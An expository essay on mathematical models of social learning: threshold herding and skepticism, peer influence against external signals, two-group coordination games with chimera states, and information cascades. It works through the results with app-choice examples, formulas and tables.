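The agents in the threshold learning model have no memory, so the only trace of an agent's past is her current action. This restriction is deliberate, because an agent who remembered all her signals could solve the problem alone by going with the majority of them. The model is intended for complex questions such as climate change, where the consequences of a choice appear only later and most people hold an opinion with some confidence but never become experts.

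Under this assumption, they derive the threshold rule from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Measure the weight of each piece of evidence by the logarithm of the odds that it is right, so that the weights of independent pieces add up. Let a be the weight an agent gives her current choice, s the weight she gives a new signal, and b the weight she gives each of her k neighbors. If the signal contradicts her choice and a share f of her neighbors side with the signal, she should switch when

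s + bkf > a + bk(1 − f)

Solving for f gives her threshold:

T = 1/2 + (a − s) / (2bk)

This gives T a clearer meaning than "trust in the crowd". An agent's threshold is low if she trusts the latest signal more than her current choice, and high if the reverse is true. The more she trusts her neighbors, as measured by b, the closer T gets to one half from either side. Herding and skeptical agents therefore differ in how they weigh new evidence against their existing opinion, and both would move toward majority rule if they trusted their neighbors more. The neighbors' combined weight can't exceed a + s, because they could then make an agent abandon a choice that her own signal had just supported, which the model doesn't allow.

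At the start of the model, an agent's current choice rests on a single signal, and her next signal will be equally good. If she weighed the two equally, a would equal s and T would be one half, the only value that always works. A population with a T of 0.2 or 0.8 at that point is misjudging its own evidence. The derivation also keeps the weights fixed as the population changes, whereas a fully rational agent would keep revising them.

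The cut-off at T is perfectly sharp. If an agent just below her threshold had a small chance of switching anyway, a frozen population would learn, because right signals are more common than wrong ones and more of her neighbors support them. These slips would favor the better action, whereas the coin tosses in Nowak and Sznajd-Weron's model pull a deadlock toward an even split. But the population would learn very slowly. When González-Avella and colleagues blurred the cut-off in simulations, large populations stayed frozen for as long as the simulations ran.

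Finally, the model assumes that everyone has the same T and never adjusts it. The paper leaves unequal thresholds for later work, but its equation shows that, as in the symmetrical model, the average threshold can be misleading. With a p of 0.6, a population split equally between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 stays at 60 percent on A, although its average threshold is one half. If just over half of the population instead has a T of 0.5, and the rest are split equally between 0.2 and 0.8, the average is the same but everyone learns. The students with a T of 0.5 all move to A, which brings its total share above 80 percent. Those with a T of 0.2 then stop leaving A, and those with a T of 0.8 see enough support to join.

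### When the right answer changes

In the model, the better action stays better. Suppose instead that everyone has settled on A, and then a faulty update makes A the less reliable app, so that 60 percent of new reviews favor B. A student who reads a review favoring B sees nobody using B and stays with A. This happens for every T above zero, so the population stays locked in to A however many reviews arrive.

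The thresholds that let a population learn an answer also prevent it from learning that the answer has changed. A population with a T of 0.2, which never agreed on an answer, does much better after the update. Its members still follow their latest review, so A's share falls from 60 percent toward 40 percent and drops below half after about 0.7 units of time.

De Domenico, Caccioli and Livan (2025), in *Peer influence breaks ergodicity in an opinion dynamics model with external information*, study a similar conflict between agreement and responsiveness, using payoffs in place of a threshold. Each agent holds option 1 or option 0. At every step, all agents see the same external signal X, which equals +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and which is drawn afresh each time. If a share f of the population holds option 1, the payoffs are:

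option 1: γf + (1 − γ)X

option 0: γ(1 − f) − (1 − γ)X

Agents give their peers a weight γ between 0 and 1. In the main version, they almost always choose the option with the higher payoff. They all start on the same option.

Under this rule, when X is +1, option 1 has the higher payoff if f is larger than 3/2 − 1/γ. With a γ of 0.8, for example, agents follow the signal only if more than 25 percent of the population already holds the option it favors. The required share falls to zero when the weight γ is 2/3, so at lower values agents will follow a signal even toward an option that nobody holds. If γ is above 2/3, a unanimous population keeps its current option whatever the signal is.

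In simulations with 500 agents and a p of 0.6, De Domenico and colleagues found a critical weight of 0.69. It is slightly above 2/3 because the agents' choices are slightly random, so a few agents occasionally move first and make it easier for the rest to follow. When choices were much more random, the sharp transition disappeared, and a higher peer weight gradually canceled the influence of the signal.

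Below the critical weight, the entire population follows each new draw of the signal, jumping back and forth between the options and spending about 60 percent of its time on the one the signal usually favors. This is no more accurate than one person with one signal, because everyone sees the same signal and the group has no additional information to pool.

Memory helps the agents filter out noise but makes them more likely to get stuck on a wrong answer. De Domenico and colleagues let them respond to the average of the last 200 signals, which lowered the critical weight from 0.69 to 0.37. With a p of 0.6, this average is usually close to 0.2, much weaker than a single signal, which is always +1 or −1. The average has to exceed γ/(2(1 − γ)) to move a unanimous population, and an average of exactly 0.2 does so only if γ is below about 0.29. The simulated value of 0.37 is higher because the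 average sometimes rises well above 0.2 by chance.

Memory also delays the response to a real change. Suppose γ is 0.25 and the signal favors option 1 for a long time, then favors option 0 just as strongly. The population would typically take about 180 steps to switch, because the old signals have to drop out of the average first.

Sparse networks made little difference in this model. The critical weight without memory was 0.71 on a random network with an average of ten neighbors, and about 0.7 on scale-free networks and networks divided into communities. A likely reason is that the population starts unanimous and everyone gets the same signal, so there are no local clusters of dissent for a sparse network to preserve.

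The probability p is fixed in those simulations, so the signal changes from step to step but the truth does not. *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (Kong, Leonard and Hein, 2026) lets the true state flip back and forth between +1 and −1. Each agent makes her own noisy observation of the state and adds her neighbors' choices from the previous step, each multiplied by a social weight ω. If all k of her neighbors chose the old answer, she switches only if her own observation favors the new one by more than ωk.

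Raising the social weight from zero at first makes the group more accurate, because other agents' choices help cancel the noise in each agent's observation. Above a critical value, accuracy drops sharply and can fall below what agents would achieve by ignoring one another. The group then keeps its answer when the truth changes, even as its members' own observations increasingly contradict it.

This sudden collapse occurs when agents observe only a choice between two actions, or when they attend only to the strongest few messages they receive. If they instead share their full numerical estimates, accuracy declines gradually at high social weights, without lock-in. Agents who see only actions cannot distinguish someone who barely prefers A from someone who is certain of it.

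Agents with few neighbors are the first to respond to a change. With an ω of 0.5, an agent with two neighbors needs an observation above 1 to break with them, while an agent with eight needs one above 4. This fits what *When less is more* (Talamali, Saha and Marshall, 2021) reports about groups of robots, which adapted better to changes when their communication range was shorter.

Kong and colleagues also tested a remedy based on how some birds forage. Agents occasionally found out whether their current choice was right. Those who were wrong stopped listening to their neighbors, or started again if they had already stopped. This let the group follow the truth at a social weight of 4, where it would otherwise have been stuck. The group's best accuracy was slightly lower than without the remedy, but it no longer depended on setting the social weight precisely. The agents who kept listening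 benefited most, because some of their neighbors were now reporting independent observations.

### When confident people count for more

In the threshold model, every neighbor counts equally. In *Learning Whom to Trust*, Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) simulate agents who influence others more when they appear more confident. The agents repeatedly choose between two options that give rewards at random, one more often than the other. They learn from their own rewards and their neighbors', and they are drawn toward their neighbors' last choices in proportion to how confident those neighbors were.

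In this model, an agent is more confident when she sees a large difference between the options and decides quickly. She may misjudge that difference, so she can be confident and wrong. In one set of simulations, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.73 for wrong choices in the first half of a run and 0.98 for right ones.

The parameter λ sets how strongly neighbors' choices influence an agent. Near the point where agents see no difference between the options, a small lead for either one fades if λ is below a critical value and grows if λ is above it. This critical value is 2/3 at the model's default settings. The critical peer weight in De Domenico and colleagues' model is also 2/3, but this is a coincidence because the two numbers measure different things.

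Bontemps and Banerjee simulated 400 agents in two communities. With almost no social influence, many groups learned too slowly to agree before the simulation ended. With λ between 0.27 and 0.53, most groups agreed on the better option. With stronger influence, early confident mistakes could spread until everyone agreed on the worse option. If the two communities had little contact, they could also settle on different options.

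The simulations suggest that confidence makes wrong consensus more likely but isn't its main cause. In one setting, 83 percent of runs ended in wrong consensus. When every neighbor counted equally regardless of confidence, the figure fell only to 73 percent. When agents instead stopped learning from their neighbors' rewards but still followed their choices, every run ended on the better option.

Confidence also protected against wrong consensus. Confident agents in this model learn more from their own disappointments than unconfident ones do, which helps them abandon a bad choice. Fixing the rate at which agents learn from their own rewards removed this effect, and wrong consensus rose to 99 percent.

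## Two groups that must coordinate with each other

In the models above, if an agent's payoff depends on other people, the agent also learns from those people. In practice, the people we learn from and the people our payoffs depend on are often separate groups. Suppose students and teachers need an app to message each other. Students pick up their habits from other students, and teachers from other teachers, but an app is useful to a student only if teachers use it.

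Lugo and San Miguel introduced T in a model of this situation. Agents learn inside their own group and play a coordination game with the other group. Their examples include teachers and students, parents and children, and doctors and patients.

### From a doubt function to a threshold

The idea of doubt in this model comes from Cabrales and Uriarte, who studied games in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Their main example is the penalty kick in football. A kicker who always shot left would be easy to stop, so both kickers and goalkeepers have to mix left and right. Given the scoring rates that the economists Palacios-Huerta and Volij compiled from 2,717 kicks, in equilibrium kickers shoot left 36 percent of the time and goalkeepers dive left 45 percent of the time.

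Cabrales and Uriarte asked how players who imitate one another could arrive at such a mixture. They gave each agent a doubt function, d(f), where f is the share of her own group using the same strategy as she does. Her doubt falls as f rises. Their example is

d(f) = (1 − f)^α

If half of an agent's group shares her strategy, her doubt is 0.93 when her α is 0.1 and 0.001 when her α is 10.

An agent can't distinguish her own payoff from others that differ from it by less than her doubt. More doubt, or a lower payoff, makes her more likely to be dissatisfied. A dissatisfied agent then picks her next strategy, choosing each one with a probability equal to its popularity.

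The population stops changing when the ratio of payoff to doubt is the same for both strategies. The more popular strategy causes less doubt, so it must have the lower payoff. The evidence for this prediction is thin. Cabrales and Uriarte compared car sales in Germany with breakdown statistics and found that, among the three best models in each category, better-selling models tended to break down more (a correlation of 0.65). But across all models, the sign of the correlation was uncertain. Cabrales and Uriarte also cite a laboratory experiment in which the popular strategies earned more.

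In the model, agents with strong doubts reach a mixture close to the equilibrium because they keep trying both strategies. For penalty kicks, the equilibrium is stable if α is below about 0.23, which means a player has a doubt of at least 0.85 about a strategy used by half of her peers. Agents with almost no doubt drift slowly toward whatever was popular at the start.

Lugo and San Miguel replaced the function with a single number, T, so an agent either has doubts or has none. They also made payoffs a separate test and applied the idea to coordination games.

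Both papers conclude that skepticism helps, but they use the word in nearly opposite senses. Cabrales and Uriarte's skeptics succeed because they keep experimenting, while Lugo and San Miguel's skeptics succeed because having few doubts leaves them free to respond to payoffs.

### The rules of the two-group model

Lugo and San Miguel examine two games. App A stands for their strategy R and app B for their strategy L. In the symmetric game, both players get 1 if they choose the same app and 0 if they don't. The asymmetric game has the following payoffs, with the student's listed first.

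| | Teacher uses A | Teacher uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Student uses A** | 2, 2 | −b, 0 |
| **Student uses B** | 0, −b | 1, 1 |

Agreement on A is payoff-dominant. Someone who uses A when her partner does not loses b, so b measures how risky A is.

In each round, every agent plays this game with all her partners in the other group and adds up her payoffs. She then checks whether she earned the most possible from every partner, and whether more than a share T of the people she observes in her own group disagree with her. These two conditions determine which of four levels of satisfaction she has.

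| | She earned the most possible | She earned less |
|---|---|---|
| **A share below T disagrees** | satisfied: keeps her app | partly satisfied: copies the most successful person she observes, if that person earned more |
| **A share above T disagrees** | partly satisfied: copies the most successful person she observes, if that person earned more | unsatisfied: switches |

An unsatisfied agent switches without checking whether the other app would give a higher payoff. Everyone decides at the same time, unlike in the symmetrical threshold model, where agents move one by one.

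The highest possible payoff per partner is 1 in the symmetric game and 2 in the asymmetric game. A student who matches every teacher on app B therefore counts as satisfied with her payoff in the symmetric game but dissatisfied in the asymmetric one. This difference matters a great deal when T is low.

### Even starts on a complete graph

Lugo and San Miguel simulated two groups of 1,000 agents, with 500 runs for each threshold. Each agent began on a random app, so both groups started close to an even split.

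Herding populations never settled. As in the symmetrical threshold model, everyone has doubts when the split is about even, and since no agent's choice matches everyone in the other group, all agents switch. A group with 52 percent on A has 48 percent on A in the next round and 52 percent in the one after.

In skeptical populations, each group always reached agreement within itself. With a T of 0.7, for example, nobody has doubts when the group is evenly split, but everyone earns less than the maximum and looks for someone more successful to copy. On a complete graph, all students face the same teachers, so all students on the same app earn the same amount. The whole group then moves in one step to the app with the higher payoff against the teachers' current mix. The teachers do the same in response to the students' mix.

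These simultaneous moves explain why the two groups matched in only about half of the runs of the symmetric game, where the better app for a student is the one that more teachers use. The groups' initial leanings are random, so they point the same way half of the time. If both groups lean slightly toward A, everyone ends up on A. But if 51 percent of students and 49 percent of teachers are on A, the students all move to B while the teachers all move to A. The groups then stay polarized, because nobody doubts a choice that her whole group shares, and nobody can find a more successful peer when all of her peers get a payoff of zero.

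In the asymmetric game, a small lead for A among the teachers may not be enough. Let y be the share of teachers on A. Per partner, a student on A earns 2y − b(1 − y) and a student on B earns 1 − y. App A therefore pays better when

2y > (1 + b)(1 − y)

which is the same as

y > (1 + b) / (3 + b)

This payoff threshold, which is separate from T, is the share of the other group that must use A before A is worth using. Lugo and colleagues explain risk dominance by how much a person loses when she alone leaves an agreement. If the agreement is on B, she loses 1 + b, because her payoff falls from 1 to −b. If it is on A, she loses 2. The payoff threshold is the loss from leaving B divided by the sum of the two losses. When b exceeds 1, she loses more by leaving B than by leaving A, so agreement on B is risk-dominant and A is worth using only if more than half of the other group uses it.

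| b | Share of the other group that must be on A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 67% |

The 2015 version of the condition, b < 2/p − 3, is equivalent if p is the share of the other group playing B. Lugo and San Miguel describe p as the share in the agent's own group, but the agent's payoffs come from the other group. The difference is negligible when both groups start evenly split.

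With a b of 1.1, the two groups matched in almost 70 percent of runs. The payoff threshold roughly accounts for this figure. In a group of 1,000 people who choose at random, the share on A has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so it exceeds 51.2 percent, and sends the other group to A, about 22 percent of the time. The other 78 percent of the time, it sends the other group to B. Both groups end up on B in 61 percent of cases and on A in 5 percent, for a total of 66 percent. The extra matches, and most matches overall, are therefore on B, which is safer but pays less.

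The figure also depends on group size. In groups of a million, random starting shares would almost never reach 51.2 percent, so both groups would almost always move to B. Polarization from an even start would then require b to be extremely close to 1. Even with 1,000 agents, Lugo and San Miguel saw polarization only when b was around 1. In the symmetric game, the chance of polarization is one half regardless of group size.

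### Why sparse links help

On random networks where agents had an average of ten links within their own group and ten to the other group, skeptical populations matched in every run of both games, while herding populations still failed to settle.

This is surprising because sparse links usually make coordination harder when people copy successful neighbors. Lugo and San Miguel note that agents on a single random network get stuck in disagreement if they always imitate their most successful neighbor. Raducha and San Miguel (2022), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, found that such agents coordinate only if they have enough links, and that the number required depends on population size.

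The result with two groups is probably better because sparse links prevent the sudden jump. Students with different teachers earn different amounts and observe different peers, so both apps stay in use for a while in both groups. If students start moving to A while teachers are moving to B, the students still on B do well and others copy them, which can't happen on a complete graph because no students are left on B.

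Sparse links also helped the groups reach the better agreement. With ten links per student, both groups ended up on A for every tested b between 0.5 and 2. On a complete graph, both would have ended up on B when b was 2. Lugo and San Miguel attribute the difference to local doubts. If a student on B has only ten neighbors, most of them may happen to be on A, which makes her unsatisfied, so she switches.

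Local doubts can't be the whole explanation. With a T of 0.7, an agent with ten neighbors has doubts if at least eight disagree with her. At an even split, this is true of about 5 percent of agents, with as many on A as on B, so at first their switches favor neither app.

Payoffs provide the missing push toward A. Each student copies the most successful person she sees, and that person can be more likely to be on A, the riskier app, even when A pays less on average. Suppose that b is 2, that each student has ten teachers as partners, and that half of all teachers are on A. Students on B then earn 5 on average, and students on A earn 0. But a student on A with eight partners on A earns 12, while a student on B can't earn more than 10. If a student observes five peers on each app, the top earner is on A about 52 percent of the time and on B about 41 percent, with ties making up the rest.

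This advantage disappears when people have many links, because chance then has less influence on anyone's payoff. The simulations fit this explanation. The fewer links agents had, the higher b could go before agreement on A became less common. *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks*, a 2023 paper, reports that when agents copy their most successful neighbors, the population switches from one agreement to the other at the point of risk dominance only on a complete graph.

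The result depends on people copying the top earner, and experiments give some reason for caution. *Coordination on Networks* describes laboratory experiments in which subjects arranged in a ring tended toward the safer agreement, while a well-mixed group tended toward the better-paying one. This suggests that having few links doesn't by itself lead people to choose the riskier, better-paying agreement. However, the experiments didn't test the two-group model, because subjects did not learn from one group and play with another.

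### Uneven starts in the symmetric game

An even start is a special case. When Lugo and colleagues let each group start with any share of users on each app, with everyone connected, some herding populations settle and some skeptical ones do not.

Suppose that 20 percent of students and 60 percent of teachers start on A. The researchers found that as T rises, the outcome changes from endless switching to agreement on B, and then to polarization. Applying the rule round by round shows at which values of T the outcome changes, and why.

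If T is below 0.6, each group keeps switching to the option that most of the other group was using. Suppose T is 0.55, and 20 percent of students and 60 percent of teachers use A. The students on A see that 80 percent of students disagree with them, so they move to B. The students on B have no doubts, but most teachers use A, so they copy the students who use A. The share of students on A rises to 80 percent, while the share of teachers on A falls to 40 percent. Now most students use A and most teachers use B, and the same thing happens in reverse.

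If T is between 0.6 and 0.8, the students still swap apps in the first round, but no teacher has doubts, so all the teachers move to B. The 20 percent of students now on B match every teacher and earn the maximum, and the other students copy them.

If T is above 0.8, no student has doubts either. All the students move to A and all the teachers move to B, and they are stuck there.

Moderate doubts help in this example because they keep some variety in the group. The students who switched to B did so because they were uncomfortable being in the minority, not to match the teachers, but they turned out to be the ones worth copying. When T is very high, each group moves as a block and loses this variety.

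The same calculation can cover all starting points. If every combination of starting shares is equally likely, the symmetric game on a complete graph has these outcomes:

| T | Groups match | Endless switching | Polarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | 37.5% | 62.5% | none |
| **0.5** | 50% | 50% | none |
| **0.75** | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| **1** | 50% | none | 50% |

Groups match most often when T is 0.75. Below that, more skepticism reduces endless switching faster than it adds polarization, and above it the reverse is true. An experiment with only even starts would not show this peak, because every threshold clearly above one half would then give a 50% chance of matching.

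### One group settled, the other switching

In the asymmetric game, herding populations can reach a state that Lugo and colleagues call a chimera, in which one group agrees on an app while the other keeps switching. The name comes from physics, where it describes two interacting groups of oscillators when one group moves in step and the other doesn't.

Suppose b is 0.5, which makes the payoff threshold 43 percent, T is 0.25, and 10 percent of students and 35 percent of teachers start on A. The students on A see that 90 percent of students disagree with them and move to B. The students on B have no doubts, and B gives them a higher payoff because fewer than 43 percent of teachers are on A, so they stay, and all the students are now on B.

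The teachers start with 35 percent on A and 65 percent on B. Both shares exceed T, so every teacher has doubts, and none earns the maximum. They all switch, which puts 65 percent of them on A, and in the next round they all switch back.

In the symmetric game, the students' agreement on B would lead the teachers to settle on B too, because a teacher there would match every student and earn the maximum. In the asymmetric game, a teacher on B earns 1 from each student when 2 is possible, so she remains dissatisfied with her payoff. Since she also has doubts, she switches to an app that no student uses and loses money on every student.

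This explains why chimeras occur only in the asymmetric game and why the settled group is always on B. A group settled on A would let its partners earn 2, so they would join it. The chimera also depends on what agents aspire to. If they were content with the best reply to the other group's current choice, the teachers would stay on B once they got there, and the chimera would disappear.

Chimeras need a T below one half because the unsettled group needs two camps that both exceed T. The starting points that lead to one when b is 0.5 and T is 0.25 are easy to count. One group's share on A must be below T, a range of 0.25. The other group's share must be between T and the payoff threshold, a range of 0.429 − 0.25, or 0.179. Either group can play either part, so the share of all starting points is

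2T × ((1 + b)/(3 + b) − T) = 2 × 0.25 × 0.179 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent, in line with the formula that Lugo and colleagues give for this range of values.

If b is above 1, some starting points where most people choose A also lead to a chimera. With b at 3 and the same T, the paper's formulas give a total of 37.5 percent of starting points that lead to a chimera. Applying the rule to the remaining starting points gives the other outcomes.

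| Outcome when T = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups keep switching | 55% | 46% |
| Both groups on A | 29% | 10% |
| Both groups on B | 6% | 6% |
| One group on B, the other switching | 9% | 38% |

Higher risk doesn't push more of these herding populations into the safer agreement. Instead, it often brings only one of the two groups there.

Depending on T, a single starting point can lead to every kind of outcome. In an example from Lugo and colleagues, b is 3, and 78 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other begin on A. If we call these groups students and teachers, the rule puts the borders at the following values:

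| T | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| **below 0.22** | both groups keep switching |
| **0.22 to 0.40** | students on B, teachers keep switching |
| **0.40 to 0.78** | everyone on A |
| **above 0.78** | students on B, teachers on A |

The range of thresholds that leads everyone to the better app extends above and below one half, so whether a group is "herding" or "skeptical" doesn't predict success here.

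González-Avella, Lugo and San Miguel (2019), in *Coordination in a skeptical two-group population*, report that high skepticism can bring a population to the agreement with the higher payoff where lower skepticism cannot, even when that agreement is risky. For example, suppose b is 3, and 30 percent of students and 90 percent of teachers start on A. With a T of 0.6, the two groups keep switching and never agree. With a T of 0.8, all the students move to A because most teachers are there. Most teachers leave A in the same round, but the 10 percent who started on B switch to A because they have doubts. Those teachers now match every student, and the other teachers copy them.

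But with a T of 0.95, those few teachers have no doubts. All the teachers move to B just as the students arrive on A, which polarizes the population. So more skepticism helps only up to a point in this example too.

### What happens after a mistake

Under the model's rules, polarization is locked in because no agent has a reason to switch apps. But the rules assume that nobody ever uses the wrong app by accident, so they don't cover what one such accident would do.

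Suppose all students are on A and all teachers are on B in the symmetric game, and one student opens B by mistake. She matches every teacher and earns the highest possible payoff, while every other student earns nothing. She has doubts because every other student chose A, but she stays on B because nobody earned more. The other students are dissatisfied with their payoffs and copy the most successful student they see. On a complete graph, they all see her, so the entire group moves to B in the next round.

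A single mistake therefore ends the polarization, no matter how large the groups are or how skeptical their members are. In the asymmetric game, everyone ends up at the safer agreement if a student mistakenly tries B, and at the one with the higher payoff if a teacher mistakenly tries A.

This argument is based on the stated rule rather than a reported simulation, but it agrees with the researchers' mathematics. Lugo and colleagues find that the polarized states are linearly unstable, meaning that small departures from them grow. Full agreement on either app is linearly stable. If everyone is on A and one student tries B, she earns nothing, sees that all her peers disagree with her, and switches back. The simulations could still end in polarization half the time because their agents followed the rule without error.

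Timing can complicate the repair, but only because everyone moves at once. If one student and one teacher made the mistake in the same round, each group would switch to the app that the other was leaving, and they would keep missing each other.

A chimera is also fragile. In the earlier example, all the students are on B while the teachers alternate between 35 and 65 percent on A. A student who tries A in a 35 percent round earns less than her peers and goes back to B. In a 65 percent round, she earns 1.125 per teacher while her peers earn 0.35, so they all copy her. By the next round, the teachers have switched again and A earns less than B. The students then keep switching too, so neither group is settled.

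Lugo and colleagues suggest that skepticism may polarize societies. Their model supports this only for populations where everyone observes all the other members of their own group and nobody experiments. Agents in the model copy success as soon as they see it, so a lasting division between two real groups would need something the model leaves out. For example, people might not see how well a group member who chose differently is doing, or they might prefer to stay like the rest of their group.

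## Information cascades and the rational point at which to copy

In all the models above, the modeler picks T and the agents follow it. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, instead asked how much agreement among others should lead a rational person to give up her own view.

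Suppose students choose between apps A and B one at a time. One app is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Each student reads one review, which is right with probability p. She also sees what everyone before her chose, but not the reviews they read. She then makes one final choice. Nobody gains from using the same app as anyone else, so other people's choices matter only as evidence.

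### Why a lead of two is enough

By Bayes' rule, each independent review that favors A multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1 − p), and each review that favors B divides them by the same number. If a reviews favor A and b favor B, then

odds that A is better = (p/(1 − p))^(a − b)

so only the difference between the two counts matters. With a p of 0.6, each review changes the odds by a factor of 1.5.

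The first student follows her review, so her choice reveals what it said. Suppose she picks A. If the second student's review also favors A, she picks A too. If it favors B, the two reviews cancel out and the second student has no reason to prefer either app. We assume she then follows her own review, so her choice also reveals what it said.

A third student who sees two choices of A can therefore infer two reviews in favor of A, which puts the odds that A is better at 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. If her own review favors B, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1. App A still has a 60 percent chance of being better, so she picks it. She would also have picked it if her review had favored A, so the fourth student learns nothing from her choice. The fourth student and everyone after her are in the same position as the third, a situation called an information cascade.

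If the first two students choose different apps, their reviews cancel out and the third student is in the same position as the first. Students therefore follow their own reviews until one app leads by two choices, after which every later student copies the majority.

*Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (2024) states that a person should copy once the odds implied by earlier choices exceed p/(1 − p), the weight of a single signal with reliability p. A lead of one choice equals that weight, and a lead of two exceeds it. This is true for any p between one half and one, because more reliable signals strengthen a person's own evidence and her predecessors' evidence equally.

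The lead at which it becomes rational to copy depends on what people believe at the start. In an example from Banerjee, 100 people choose between two restaurants, and everyone initially believes that A has a 51 percent chance of being better. The first person's signal favors A and the other 99 signals favor B. The second person's signal cancels the first, so she follows her initial belief and chooses A. Everyone else also chooses A, although the signals together make it practically certain that B is better. A lead of one is enough here because the initial belief breaks the tie.

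The rule can also be expressed as a threshold. A student whose review favors B gives up on B if both of two earlier students chose A, if three of four did, or if six of ten did. In terms of T she is skeptical, but her threshold gets closer to one half the longer the queue stays undecided. No fixed T describes her, because a two-to-zero split and a six-to-four split give her the same amount of evidence.

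### How often the herd is right

The lead moves up or down by one with each student until it reaches two in either direction. If p is 0.6, two students in a row favor the better app with probability 0.36 and the worse one with probability 0.16. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again. The herd is therefore right with probability

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69%

It takes about four students on average to form. After ten students, fewer than 3 percent of queues are still undecided.

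A student who ignored everyone else would be right 60 percent of the time. Copying helps her, but even a herd of 10,000 students does no better than 69 percent, because the reviews of those who copied never influence anyone. Pooling 101 reviews would identify the better app about 98 percent of the time. The order of the reviews can decide which app the herd chooses. If the first two of four reviews favor A and the last two favor B, everyone uses A. Reversing the order makes everyone use B.

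The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues assumes that a student with no reason to prefer either app tosses a coin. The third student then can't be sure that two choices of A mean two favorable reviews, but she copies them anyway. In that version, the probability that the herd is right is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

which is only 63 percent when p is 0.6. The whole difference between 63 and 69 percent comes from what students do when they are indifferent. Following her own review at that point costs a student nothing and helps everyone after her.

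### What skepticism costs the skeptic

Suppose now that students don't copy at a lead of two, but keep following their own reviews until one app leads by k. The probability that the herd is right becomes

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

More skeptical students form better herds, but more slowly. With a p of 0.6:

| Lead required before copying (k) | Herd is right | Average number of students before it forms |
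|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 69% | 4 |
| 3 | 77% | 8 |
| 5 | 88% | 19 |
| 10 | 98% | 48 |

The students who hold out make this improvement possible by accepting a lower chance of choosing the better app themselves. At a lead of two, a student who copies is right 69 percent of the time, while one who follows her own review is right 60 percent of the time. At a lead of four, copying is right 84 percent of the time, and following her review is still right 60 percent of the time. If her review contradicts a lead of four, the app it favors has only a 23 percent chance of being the better one, but her successors can learn from her choice only if she chooses that app anyway.

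In a queue of 100 students, a required lead of two produces about 69 right choices on average, and a required lead of five produces about 83. A required lead of six or seven works best, producing about 84. In queues of fewer than 19 students, a lead of two does better than a lead of five because too few students come late enough to benefit.

Each student would like her predecessors to be skeptical, but has no reason to be skeptical herself. Banerjee calls the harm a copier does to those behind her the herd externality. He shows that hiding others' choices from the first few people can make a large population better off, judged before anyone knows her place in the queue. If the first 101 students chose apps without seeing one another's choices, everyone after them could follow the majority and be right about 98 percent of the time.

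A reward for originality can also make skepticism worthwhile. In Banerjee's main model, people search a large set of options for the one that works, and some have a signal about which it is. If everyone who finds the right option earns the same amount, an informed person ignores her signal once two people have chosen the same option, unless the signal matches an option already chosen. If the first person to find it earns much more than the rest, as in academic research, an informed person keeps following her signal against a larger crowd. But a modest bonus may have no effect, and Banerjee doubts that anyone could design such a reward for choosing restaurants.

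Overconfidence has a similar effect, even without a reward. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Bernardo and Welch in which some entrepreneurs overestimate the quality of their own information. They copy others less than would be best for themselves, so those who come later learn more.

Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, prove that a population avoids permanent wrong cascades if people are occasionally skeptical, ignoring others and following only their own signal. The best policy is for the person at position t to do this with probability c/t, where c is a constant. The chance of a wrong choice then also falls in proportion to 1/t. The number of people who ignore others grows only with the logarithm of the queue's length, so it roughly doubles when the queue grows from 100 people to 10,000.

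*Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) finds a similar balance in networks. Too much sharing allows bad cascades that leave a constant fraction of people wrong, but too little leaves an even larger fraction wrong because each person relies on one weak signal. With the best amount of sharing on a random network, the number of people who choose wrongly grows at most logarithmically with the population.

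People who cared about their successors would also reveal their evidence at first. In *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning*, Krishnamurthy (2010) analyzes agents who aim to help the whole group and choose between revealing what they observed and copying the previous agent. Under his assumptions, the best policy is to reveal until beliefs cross a certain boundary and then copy. Even benevolent agents should therefore copy eventually, but when they should start depends on what others could still learn from them.

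### Why cascades are fragile

A herd of 10,000 students on app A contains the same evidence as a herd of three, though it may look much more convincing. Suppose a magazine publishes one new review, also right 60 percent of the time, and it favors B. The odds for A fall from 2.25 to 1.5. If the next student's own review also favors B, she has no reason to prefer either app and follows her review. Her choice is informative again, so the cascade is over. Most students may still end up on A, but they start to learn from one another again.

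In the coin-toss version, an even weaker report is enough to end the cascade, because the herd may have formed from one review and one coin toss. With a p of 0.6, a published report that is right only 54 percent of the time would be enough.

Lock-in in Arthur's model is much sturdier, since one unfavorable review matters little to people who are on A because others use it.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated how much occasional public reports raise the chance of a correct cascade. If each private signal is correct with probability p = 0.75 and indifferent people toss a coin, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 81 percent without any reports. An average of one report per 1,000 people raises this to 86 percent, and ten reports raise it to 98 percent.

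A possible example of a cascade comes from a village in New Mexico, where the share of 84 growers who planted a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent two years later. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. The example is weak evidence for cascades, since people who had eaten the corn didn't need to infer its taste from their neighbors' choices.

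Public evidence can do harm if it comes before anyone has chosen. Suppose that before the first student decides, the magazine publishes a review that is right 61 percent of the time. Her own review is slightly less accurate, so she follows the magazine's even when the two disagree. So does everyone after her, and the population is right 61 percent of the time instead of 69. A slightly better-informed first student would have the same effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from simply following the senior ones.

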